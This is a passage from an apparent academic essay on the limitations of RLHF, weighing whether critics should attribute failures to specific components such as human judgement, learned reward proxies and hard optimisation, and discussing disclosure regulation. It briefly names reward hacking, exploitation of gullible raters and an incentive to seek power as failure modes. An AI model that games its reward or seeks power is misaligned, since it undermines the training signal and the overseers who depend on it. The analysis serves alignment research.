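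Changing only the feedback does not remove the limitations that remain under every definition. Skalse and colleagues suggest alternatives that change the optimisation itself, including imitation, hard constraints on what a policy may do, and quantilisers, which pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

### Blaming the component

If the entries depend this much on the definition, critics could drop the label "RLHF" and attach each limitation to the component that causes it. Three components would cover most of the table. Unaided judgement causes the difficulty with hard tasks and much of the cost. A learned proxy causes bad generalisation from correct labels, and a proxy that gives each answer one score cannot represent circular preferences. Optimising hard for a reward based on outcomes causes reward hacking and the incentive to seek power.

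Developers can see what to change more easily from a claim about one component than from a claim about RLHF as a whole. If people reading code without tools miss most of the subtle bugs, a developer can give them tools. "RLHF won't scale" leaves open whether to hire experts, buy a critic, retrain the reward model or give up reinforcement learning. A claim about a component also stays true whatever the method is called. People disagreed about whether Claude's good behaviour counted for or against RLHF, but they could have agreed on which labels came from AI if Anthropic had published the details. Claims about components also work for training runs that mix methods, such as one that scores maths with a program and conversation with a reward model.

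The theorems fit this scheme well because they make assumptions about components. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to a proxy that nobody updates, and Lang and colleagues' result applies to a judge who sees an incomplete record. A developer can check a system for either feature without deciding whether to call it RLHF.

Some limitations cannot be traced to a single component of RLHF. A gullible rater does little harm until training exploits that gullibility, so the problem comes from human judgement and optimisation together. Interaction between components also causes the errors that build up when a reward model and a policy shape each other's data. Conflict between groups of people does not come from any component. A critic who examined each component separately could approve them all and miss the problems they cause together. Casper and colleagues warn that RLHF calls for special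 caution because people will struggle to notice many of its failures, and that warning applies to the whole procedure.

Dropping the name would also make public debate harder. Critics and policymakers have to refer to what companies deploy, and few voters or legislators will follow an argument about learned proxies. A disclosure rule of the kind Casper and colleagues propose also needs a term for the companies it covers. If that term is "RLHF" in the pipeline sense, a company can escape the rule by switching to direct preference optimisation. A rule that lists components is harder to evade, but it is longer and may need a new entry whenever developers invent a new source of reward. Regulators would also have to know which components a company uses to tell whether the rule applied, and companies often keep that secret.
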